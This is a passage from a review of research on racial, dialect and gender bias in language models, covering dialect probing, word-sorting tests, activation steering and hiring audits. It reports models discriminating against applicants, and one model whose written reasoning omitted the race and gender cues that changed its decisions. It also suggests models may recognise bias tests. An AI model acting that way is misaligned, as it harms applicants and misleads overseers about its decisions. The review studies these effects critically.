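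The experiment is unlike a real trial, because the tweets have nothing to do with any crime and the method leaves the model no way to answer that a tweet proves nothing. The overall rates are therefore close to meaningless. In a similar test of intelligence, GPT-4 classed 94.5 per cent of AAE speakers as having a low IQ, but also 83 per cent of SAE speakers. The models tended to choose death more often for women, whatever the dialect, although American courts rarely sentence women to death. Only the difference between the dialects is informative, and it shows that dialect can change a decision when the model has no other evidence. Hofmann and colleagues left out other evidence to isolate this effect. Real evidence might reduce it, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

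### Dialect, slang or bad spelling

The translations change word choice as well as grammar. One replaces "trippin" with "overreacting", which makes the SAE version both more formal and more standard. The models might therefore be reacting to slang, to dialects in general, or to any departure from standard spelling. Hofmann and colleagues tested these explanations by measuring how strongly the models associated the 1933 stereotypes with other kinds of text.

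They compared short phrases that differ in a single feature, such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking". On average, each of the eight AAE features they tested strengthened the stereotypes. The habitual "be" in the first phrase had the largest effect (0.111), and a missing verb ending, as in "she sing", had the smallest (0.013). In longer sentences, three or more features had over twice the effect of one.

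Next they used stories that other researchers had translated into three dialects. On average, AAE scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006, the last too close to zero to count as an effect. Appalachian English shares features such as "ain't" with AAE, and its speakers face some of the same stereotypes. In RoBERTa, however, Indian English scored almost as high as AAE, 0.046 against 0.053.

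Finally, Hofmann and colleagues damaged the SAE tweets by inserting, deleting and swapping letters and words at random. The damaged tweets scored 0.048, about half as much as the AAE tweets (0.097), even though they were much harder for the models to predict. Hofmann and colleagues argue that if the models simply penalised non-standard text, the damaged tweets should have scored higher than the AAE tweets. They attribute the remaining effect to edits that happen to imitate AAE, for example by dropping "is". An error that does not occur in AAE, "he am going", had no effect. Still, an effect half as large is a lot to attribute to accidental imitation, and part of the effect measured with the tweets may be a general penalty for careless writing.

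These controls mostly covered GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. Only the test with several features per sentence included GPT-3.5, and none included GPT-4, so the other explanations remain possible for GPT-4.

### Larger models and preference training

Larger models were better at predicting African American English text and showed less overt prejudice, but their covert stereotypes were stronger. Among the four sizes of T5, the strength of the 1933 stereotypes rose from 0.005 in the smallest to 0.113 in the largest. The trend is less regular than Hofmann and colleagues suggest. Stereotype strength hardly differs among the four sizes of GPT-2, and the largest size class contains only GPT-3.5, which differs from the other models in much more than size.

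The researchers measured the effect of preference training by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it. Favourability below is the average rating of the top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourability, overt | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, covert | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength, overt | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, covert | 0.153 | 0.187 |

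Of these changes, only the two in overt stereotypes are statistically significant. The gap between open and hidden attitudes widened because the open ones improved. In their discussion, Hofmann and colleagues describe models with preference training as having stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison does not support that claim. It also does not prove that the training had no effect on covert prejudice, because it involves one pair of models and nine prompts, and OpenAI had made other changes between the two models besides the preference training.

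The researchers argue that the pattern arises because people know about overt racism and look for it, so filtering and preference training both target open abuse. Web text also contains subtler material, such as parodies of the way black people speak, and the common datasets for preference training have no examples that would teach a model to treat AAE and SAE speakers alike.

### Sorting words between two names

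Bai and colleagues looked for covert bias without using dialect. Like the embedding tests, their method adapts the Implicit Association Test, but it needs only a model's written answers, so it also works on most leading models, whose internal numbers are not public. The prompt gives a list of words and asks the model to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each. Half the words might be about weddings and home, and the other half about the office.

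If $s_a$ is Julia, $s_b$ is Ben, $X_a$ is the wedding list and $X_b$ is the office list, then

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a, X_a)}{N(s_a, X_a)+N(s_a, X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b, X_b)}{N(s_b, X_a)+N(s_b, X_b)} - 1$$

where $N(s, X)$ is the number of words from list $X$ that the model pairs with name $s$. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In the paper's worked example, Julia gets three of the seven wedding words and Ben gets six of the seven office words, so the bias is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

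That calculation divides by the length of each list, whereas the formula divides by the number of words each name receives. Julia has four words here, three of them about weddings, and Ben has ten, six of them about the office, so the formula gives 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. The two methods always agree on the direction of the bias, and give the same score when each name receives half the words. When GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "boy" and "girl", it assigned five of the seven sciences to "boy" and five of the seven humanities to "girl", which scores 0.43 by either method. When it sorted 16 words between "black" and "white", it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", for the maximum score of 1.

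The researchers ran the test on eight models, all with preference training: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. They took 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health from tests on people, and found bias on 19 of them, all except those about Asian and Hispanic names. One of the 19 was sexual orientation, where the models leaned in favour of gay people, so not all of the biases were familiar prejudices.

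A second test, the relative decision test, has the model choose between two people. In one version, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then decides which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In another, it decides which of two candidates, one black and one white, to recommend as an executive and which as a secretary. An unbiased model would make the stereotyped choice half the time. The models again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, this time with Buddhism and body weight as the exceptions. The bias was weaker than in the sorting test. The models refused to answer about a fifth of the decision prompts and none of the sorting prompts.

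### Prejudice or compliance

A model that pairs "wedding" with Julia may only be following the prompt, which contains two names and two obvious groups of words and does not allow "neither" as an answer. A person who despised the stereotype might fill in the list the same way, assuming that was the point of the exercise. Critics have long made the same objection to the Implicit Association Test, arguing that it may measure familiarity with a stereotype rather than belief in it.

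Compliance can explain why a model separates the words so neatly, but not the direction, since a model could comply just as well by giving the wedding words to Ben half the time. The consistent direction shows that the models have learned the stereotypes. This is unsurprising, because a model must have learned a stereotype to recognise it in a user's question. Bai and colleagues make a similar point and say they don't necessarily want a model that scores zero.

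Whether a model acts on the association matters more. Bai and colleagues found that when GPT-4 sorted words in a more stereotyped way, it also tended to make more stereotyped decisions. The odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were 2.68 times as high at a bias score of 1 as at a score of 0. If the decisions split evenly at a score of 0, about 73 per cent would go against that group at a score of 1. But GPT-4 made each decision just after sorting the words, in the same prompt, so it may have continued the pattern it had started. The decisions also reused the themes of the sorting task, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge may make the decision test less realistic.

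GPT-4 was less biased when asked about one person at a time. For example, it recommended science to female students 91 per cent of the time and the humanities every time. The bias is strongest when a model must assign two options to two people who differ in little besides their group. Employers compare applicants, but they usually know more about them than a name. Matched guise probing is less open to the objection that the model is only complying with the prompt, because it is given one tweet at a time and isn't asked to contrast two groups.

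### When "black" is a colour

Some of the highest scores in the sorting test involve "black" and "white", which also name colours. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that this ambiguity explains why a model can be fair when asked openly and biased when sorting words. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had only been pretrained, with an aligned version, which Meta had trained further to be helpful and harmless. Some prompts asked whether the model agreed with statements linking black people to guilt, weapons or negative traits. Others asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words on the same themes.

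Alignment cut agreement with the open statements from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. But it raised the share of anti-black answers in the pairing task from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, where an unbiased model would score 50 per cent. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so a slight preference can produce a figure close to 100 per cent, as with the yes-or-no hiring rule. The figures therefore measure the direction of the preference better than its strength.

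The figure was almost unchanged, at 93.6 per cent, when Sun and colleagues made it clear that the words meant colours, but it dropped to 38.5 per cent when they used names such as DeShawn and Jake. They suggest that the aligned model treats "black" and "white" as colours unless something in the prompt points to race. In their account, the model's safeguards against racist answers depend on a representation of race, and without one they don't suppress the association between "black" and unpleasant things.

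To test this, they examined the smaller Llama 3 8B with a technique called activation patching. As a model processes a text, it computes a set of numbers, or activations, for each word at each of its layers. The researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a different prompt, which asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. They then measured how much this changed the probability of each answer:

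$$r = \Delta P(\text{colour}) - \Delta P(\text{race})$$

A positive score means the copied activations push the answer towards colour. The aligned model scored 0.188 on the ordinary pairing task and 0.189 when the prompt specified colours, but −0.345 with names. The base model scored −0.022 on the ordinary task, so its activations carried both meanings about equally.

If this account is right, adding race to the activations should reduce the bias. The researchers recorded the activations for the phrase "Race: black and white" and put them into the aligned model while it did the pairing task. Anti-black answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. This technique, called activation steering, worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after the 18th of the model's 32 layers.

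The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. They wrote 431 questions that used "black" and "white" ambiguously, with answers that treated the words as races. Anti-black answers in the pairing task fell by 54.9 percentage points, to 42.4 per cent, and the model also agreed with fewer openly prejudiced statements. After they fine-tuned all the layers, the model gave no definite answer to about 17 per cent of the questions, compared with 0.7 per cent before. Changing only the early layers kept this to 3.7 per cent.

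The steering experiment is better evidence for the mechanism because it changes little except the meaning of two words. The fine-tuning examples also taught the model to discuss racial disparities, which might have reduced the bias by itself. Both experiments used the 8B model, which agreed with 61.1 per cent of the openly prejudiced statements before any treatment. Its safeguards were already weak, so it is a poor substitute for the 70B model that the theory is meant to explain.

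If the model treats "black" as a colour, the original result may reflect the symbolism of colours in English rather than an association between black people and guilt. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly take it as racial. That standard is sensible for what a chatbot writes in public, but it makes the pairing task weak evidence of how the model would treat a black applicant, and the result for names was in the opposite direction.

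The word "black" is ambiguous in a way that the grammar of African American English (AAE) is not. But a model might still fail to connect a tweet in AAE with race. If so, its safeguards would not apply, and naming the dialect ought to help.

### Two dialects side by side

Telling a model which dialect a text is in often increases its bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-4.0-mini rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. Some prompts showed the model one tweet at a time, and others showed it both versions of the same message. Half the experiments also told it which dialect each tweet was in.

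Cohen's $d$ here is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. When shown one tweet at a time, all three models rated AAE lower on positive traits and higher on negative ones. The gap was largest for traits such as articulation ($d$ = 0.59 to 0.69) and smallest for determination (below 0.2). Showing the models both tweets together widened most of the gaps, and DeepSeek-V3's gaps grew by about 52 per cent on average.

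The traits with the largest gaps are partly judgements about formal writing, and the prompts asked the models to rate the tweet, not its author. So a low mark for articulation might reflect the conventions of formal English more than a racial stereotype. Such a mark would still be harmful, because AAE has consistent grammatical rules and a speaker who follows them is not being inarticulate. A side-by-side comparison makes this problem worse because the tweets differ in almost nothing but dialect.

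When the prompt named the dialect, Llama and DeepSeek were less biased if given one tweet at a time, but DeepSeek and the OpenAI model were more biased if given tweets side by side. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found, but the two teams used different prompts. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and included no tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and included the tweet. Preference training may well teach a model to speak favourably of black people without teaching it anything about African American English.

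Results from Germany fit this explanation. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) adapted both of Bai and colleagues' tests to seven dialects, including Bavarian and Alemannic. They tested ten models: two sizes each of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse, the German model Leo-HessianAI 70B, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Each prompt described a dialect writer and a standard German writer, either by naming the dialect or by quoting a passage. All ten models linked dialect writers with negative traits, and naming the dialect produced more bias than quoting it. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, so slang is less likely to explain the bias here than it is for tweets.

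The researchers chose traits that earlier surveys had connected with dialect speakers. One trait, friendliness, was positive, but the models reversed it and linked dialect writers with unfriendly words. Another, living in the country, is partly accurate because German dialects have more speakers in rural areas. In the decision test, the models tended to recommend dialect writers for jobs that need less education, such as farm work instead of psychiatry.

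Sun and colleagues' remedy of making the model more aware of the group could therefore backfire for dialects. Kondapally and colleagues tried a different kind of fine-tuning, training Llama 3.1 8B to give each AAE tweet the ratings it had originally given the SAE version. For tweets rated singly, their introduction lists intelligence and articulation among the traits that improved, but their results section lists both among those that got worse. When the model rated the two versions side by side, bias fell on four traits and rose on the other eight. Simply asking for fair ratings often helped, but the effect varied with the wording and between runs.

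### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested whether this changes the results of Bai and colleagues' sorting test. They used 15 stereotypes for which the original study had found consistent bias, and ran the test on each one 50 times with reasoning and 50 times without.

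| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI they had to compare two different models, and for Llama they could only prompt it to think step by step. All of these models and GPT-5 Mini had been released by 2025, so the scores may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

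Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause", and found no significant change in any model. They suggest that reasoning gives a model more opportunity to apply the social norms it learned in training, and those norms don't cover words like "cause". This fits Sun and colleagues' account. Reasoning reduced bias most on the stereotype about race and guilt, where the racial meaning is hard to miss, and least on skin tone, where the words "dark" and "light" have many other uses.

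A model that writes out its reasoning might also detect that it is being tested for prejudice. Apsel and Jones did not analyse the reasoning text, which might have shown whether this happened. They warn that the lower scores could mean less bias or just better answers on this task. They did not try matched guise probing, which would be harder to recognise as a test because a single tweet gives little hint that anyone is comparing dialects.

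## Experiments on language models that screen job applicants

A stereotype in a language model keeps an applicant from getting a job only if it changes the model's decision. Researchers test this by submitting applications that are identical except for the name and counting how often the decision changes. Economists developed this experiment, called a paired-resume audit, to study human employers, so researchers can compare the models' results with those of humans.

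### Audits of human employers

Real applicants differ in schooling and experience as well as race, so employers may reject more Black than white applicants for reasons other than prejudice. Auditors avoid this problem by inventing applicants and assigning their names at random. If employers then respond less often to names that most Americans associate with Black people, the names must be the cause. A name can also suggest social class, so the experiment does not perfectly isolate the effect of race.

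The usual measure is the callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share of applicants whom employers contact. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago using Black-sounding and white-sounding names, which were later used to test word embeddings. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the experiment's callback gap at about 3.2 percentage points. Employers contacted roughly 6.5 per cent of applicants with Black-sounding names and 9.7 per cent of those with white-sounding names.

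In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They found an average gap of 2.1 points in favour of white names and no significant average gap between men and women. Gao and colleagues cite a racial gap of 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap within employers.

### Counting the pairs that differ

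Gao and colleagues had language models decide whether to offer job applicants a phone interview. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, chosen to match the companies in the 2022 experiment, and made up four pairs of applicants for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The model received one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no".

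Let $N$ be the number of pairs. In $a$ of them the model calls both applicants, in $b$ only the white one and in $c$ only the Black one. The callback gap in percentage points is then

$$100\left(\frac{a+b}{N} - \frac{a+c}{N}\right) = 100 \times \frac{b-c}{N}$$

Pairs in which both applicants succeed cancel out, and pairs in which both fail add nothing, so the gap depends only on pairs with different outcomes, known as discordant pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo called only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, so its gap is 100 × (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

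If race made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses one expects about 698 heads, and the count strays from that by more than 37 only about one time in 20. Here it strays by 255. McNemar's test expresses the same comparison as a single number:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1{,}396} \approx 186$$

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The four pairs for one job are not fully independent, so the researchers also resampled whole advertisements 2,000 times. This gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

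Gao and colleagues describe the model's gap as larger than the human one, but it is larger only than the 1.6-point human figure, not the 2.1-point average. Comparing percentage points also hides a big difference in selectivity between the model and human employers. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 per cent of applicants, so a Black name reduced the chance of a call by only about 2 per cent in relative terms, compared with a third in Boston and Chicago.

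### Fourteen models

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on 13 later models. They also compared men with women of the same race, in 48,048 pairs per model. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured white names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women. The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.

| Model | Released | Race gap (points) | Only white applicant called | Only Black applicant called | Gender gap (points) |
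|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
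| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names, and the only one that clearly favoured men. With so many tests, a few gaps will look significant by chance. After a correction for this, seven of the 13 later models still favoured Black names and the other six showed no clear gap. Nine of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed almost no gap by race or gender.

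The test was much simpler than real screening. The advertisement gave only the company, job title, location and date, with no description of the work, and the applicant was a short structured record instead of a written resume. The models answered in one word. The researchers switched off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning. Reasoning might have changed its answers, as it did for some models in the word-sorting test. Many of the 14 models are also their makers' smaller, cheaper versions. GPT-oss-120b called 13 per cent of applicants in the race test and 45 per cent in the gender test, a difference that is hard to explain because the profiles were of the same kind.

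Names can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for GPT-3.5-turbo, but its differences happened to favour each group equally often. GPT-oss-120b was less consistent. In the race test, it called about 3,100 white applicants, and in 1,382 of those cases it turned down a Black applicant with the same record. It turned down white applicants in favour of their Black counterparts about as often.

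Some of this may be unrelated to names, because a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt, even at the setting meant to prevent this. Gao and colleagues report no control test in which both applicants had the same name, so the share due to chance is unknown.

### Race and gender together

Averaging results for men and women can hide a bias against one sex. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented resumes from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the work experience, education and skills at random from real distributions. The table compares each group with white men, and its last column assumes that an employer hires everyone who scores at least 80, which would be about 35 per cent of applicants.

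| Group | Score | Chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 | +1.7 points |
| White women | +0.223 | +1.4 points |
| Black men | −0.303 | −1.4 points |

Compared with applicants with white names, those with Black names scored 0.156 points higher among women and 0.303 lower among men. These differences nearly cancel, leaving an average racial gap of about 0.07, so a researcher who compared Black with white applicants without separating women from men might have concluded that race hardly mattered. Even a third of a point on a 100-point scale can move people across a cutoff.

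An and colleagues' 2025 version in PNAS Nexus covers several models, including GPT-4o. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* reports that the preference for women and the penalty for Black men appeared in models from different developers. Gao and colleagues also wrote profiles for all four groups but published only averages by race and by gender, so a model with no racial gap in their table could still favour Black women and penalise Black men.

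The two teams also found opposite gender biases in GPT-3.5, which favoured women in An and colleagues' experiment and men in Gao and colleagues'. The teams may have used different versions of the model, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other resume experiments on a single version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. The resumes and the wording of the question seem to matter as much as the model.

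A language model can favour women on one question about a resume and men on another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 120 real resumes to seven models from 2023 and early 2024. They asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire the person and what salary to offer, each in a separate conversation. The models were 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same resume, and they generally rated women higher. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower salaries on average. The overall difference was under three cents in the dollar, and the largest in any industry was 11 cents, for consultants assessed by Mistral 7B.

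These results also weaken the idea that language models favoured men until 2024. Llama 2 13B came out in 2023, months after GPT-3.5-turbo, and with one of the prompts it was up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for men may be due more to that model and to Gao and colleagues' test than to a bias shared by models of its generation.

### Ranking resumes by similarity

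Instead of asking a chatbot about each of thousands of applications, an employer can use software that turns the job description and every resume into vectors and shortlists the resumes closest to the description. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, as the tests on word embeddings do, but its vectors come from language models and represent whole documents.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three language models built on Mistral 7B. They gave 554 real resumes different first names and the surname Williams, then compared the resumes with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each description, they kept the 10 per cent of resumes that matched most closely and checked whether one group's names appeared more often than another's. White names did significantly better in 85.1 per cent of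 the tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names did better in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every test that compared the two.

These percentages show how often a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so the 85.1 per cent cannot be compared directly with GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points.

The racial result depends heavily on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names, to match the two groups' shares of the American population. When they switched to white names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and Black names did better in 51.9 per cent of tests and white names in 22.2 per cent.

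Much of the original bias may therefore have been against unusual names. If Black applicants' names are less common in the training text, a rare name would still act as a proxy for race, and the ranking would exclude more Black applicants even if the model had learned nothing negative about them. Researchers need to match names for frequency to isolate what a model has learned about race, but an employer checking whom the software excludes needs to use the names that people actually have.

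### Realistic prompts

Developers often tell a model not to discriminate, and in simple tests this works well. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that the instruction stops working when the prompt is more realistic. They took real resumes from information technology, changed the names, and included one of four warnings against discrimination. With little other context, four open models had racial gaps of no more than about 2 percentage points. When they added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

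The company in that test was Meta, whose careers page includes language about welcoming "people from all backgrounds". Karvonen and Marks suspected that such phrases caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted the phrases. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants and women.

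The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 resumes when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either and covered only experience and skills.

Removing the names would still leave proxies for race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni group to anonymous resumes, using either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the graduates of the historically Black colleges. The colleges differ in other ways, including prestige, so this test alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

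The researchers had more success with changing the numbers inside the model. As in the work on word embeddings, they looked for a direction that separates the groups. They took the average activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, subtracted one from the other, and rescaled the result to get a direction $u$ of length 1. They then changed every activation $v$ to

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - m)\,u$$

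where $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along $u$. If the averages are 1 and 3, for example, the edit moves everything to 2. The model still processes the name, but this direction no longer separates Black from white applicants. They did the same for gender.

The edit cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked on the college affiliations, although the researchers had found the directions in a separate set of invented texts. This is the best evidence that the colleges had affected the decisions partly because they signaled race. Subtracting a gender direction from word embeddings had left most of the stereotypes recoverable. The same may be true of this edit, but it did change the decisions, which are what Karvonen and Marks measured. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 percentage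 points, for Mistral Small 24B, and 3.7, for Gemma 3 12B. An employer who rents a model over the internet can't make this edit, because it requires access to the model's activations.

### Choosing the better applicant

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise the better of two candidates, because a program that chose applicants at random would have no racial gap but would be useless. From 186 real job descriptions, they generated resumes that met exactly the stated requirements, then made stronger or weaker versions by adding or removing one to three qualifications. The model could choose either candidate or decline to choose.

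When the candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better one at least 98 per cent of the time. When they differed by one, accuracy depended on which model had written the resumes. GPT-5 was right 83 or 90 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 87 or 93 per cent, and GPT-4o-mini was right 50 or 59 per cent. Most models erred by declining to choose, but Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest racial gap of Gao and colleagues' later models, chose the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors.

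The researchers then gave the models equally qualified candidates with different names, or with awards from associations for a particular race or gender. When the models had to choose, they tended to favor women over men and Black candidates over white ones, though GPT-5 was close to even. The pattern varied by job and was weaker, or reversed, for a sales position that required German.

In experiments by Castleman and colleagues, applicants' names affected the models' choices mainly when candidates were about equally qualified. When one candidate was better qualified, the models made mistakes in favour of each group at similar rates. These results support a milder conclusion than the researchers' warning that training against bias may cause race and gender to override qualifications. Still, employers who receive hundreds of similar applications often have to choose between nearly equal candidates,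 so names could affect many decisions.

The order of the applications can matter far more than the names. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman from a mixed pair 54.8 per cent of the time, but chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8 per cent of the time. If the order is random, this position bias hurts no group on average, but an employer who listed candidates alphabetically would give some surnames a lasting advantage.

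Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found the same weakness in newer models. Their November 2026 audit tested MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-oss-120b on 210 resumes for 14 jobs in India. All four models chose the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first.

In the same experiment, the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's resume. MiniMax-M3's average score for the resume fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time. An audit that records only yes-or-no answers, like Gao and colleagues', can similarly miss a name's effect unless it changes the model's decision.

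Roy and colleagues state that they found little or no name bias in any of the four models. This fairly describes their main test, which compared surnames from India's officially disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames, but not an appendix that compared ten groups of names by ethnicity and gender. In the appendix, they found 29 significant differences for Nemotron and none for the other three models. For one orthopaedic surgeon's resume, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

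### Overcorrection or progress

Since GPT-3.5-turbo, most of the racial gaps in these experiments have favoured Black applicants, apart from the penalty for Black men and the results for similarity ranking. Developers may have overcorrected. Preference training teaches models to avoid seeming prejudiced, which may lead them to favour minority applicants. Gerszberg and colleagues and Castleman and colleagues both suggest similar explanations.

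Gao and colleagues argue that early models copied the prejudice in their training text, later ones overcorrected, and better training is now bringing them back to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this account, with racial gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14. Across all the models in the table, the gender gaps fit it but the racial gaps do not. The average gap in favour of women fell from 2.3 points among 2024 models to 0.8 among 2025 models and 0.3 among 2026 models. The average gap in favour of Black names was 1.0, 0.5 and 0.9 points for the same years, and GLM-5.1, the newest model, had the second-largest gap in that direction. These averages are a rough guide, because each year's models come from a different mix of companies and sizes.

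If the same kind of training had led the models to favour both Black applicants and women, models with larger racial gaps would tend to have larger gender gaps. Gao and colleagues report such a correlation, but it disappears without GPT-3.5-turbo, falling from 0.31 across the 13 models with both figures to −0.07. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had by far the largest gap in favour of women and no clear racial gap.

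Nobody has shown that preference training caused the reversal, because none of these experiments ran the direct test of giving the same resumes to a model before and after that training. Recent models may also recognise the test. Gao and colleagues took their applicants' names from the two best-known hiring experiments, and a model trained on descriptions of those experiments could identify what is being tested. Such recognition would not easily explain the preference for graduates of historically Black colleges.

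Overcorrection still describes most results since 2024 better than progress does, whatever caused it. The evidence for progress is the shrinking gender gaps and the near-zero gaps of a few models, such as GPT-5.4-mini. Those near-zero gaps come from very bare prompts, and the models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked neutral until the prompts became realistic. Names are also only one cue. A model that favours Black names may still steer a person who writes in African American English toward less prestigious jobs, as some older models did in the dialect tests.

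For a rejected applicant, bias against white men is no more acceptable than bias against Black women. A half-point gap is still better than a two-point gap, whichever group it favors, and an employer can measure the gap before using the model.

### Software compared with recruiters

Software can be biased and still be fairer than the people it replaces. In Gao and colleagues' audit, 12 of the 13 later models had a racial callback gap smaller in size than the 2.1-point average among large employers in the 2022 experiment. But the employers had far more information about the job, and they judged different applications from the models. A proper comparison would need both to assess the same applicants.

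Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared human and AI evaluations of real applicants, using interviews rather than resumes. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. Some applicants recorded answers to interview questions with no interviewer present. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then independently scored the same 1,019 interviews.

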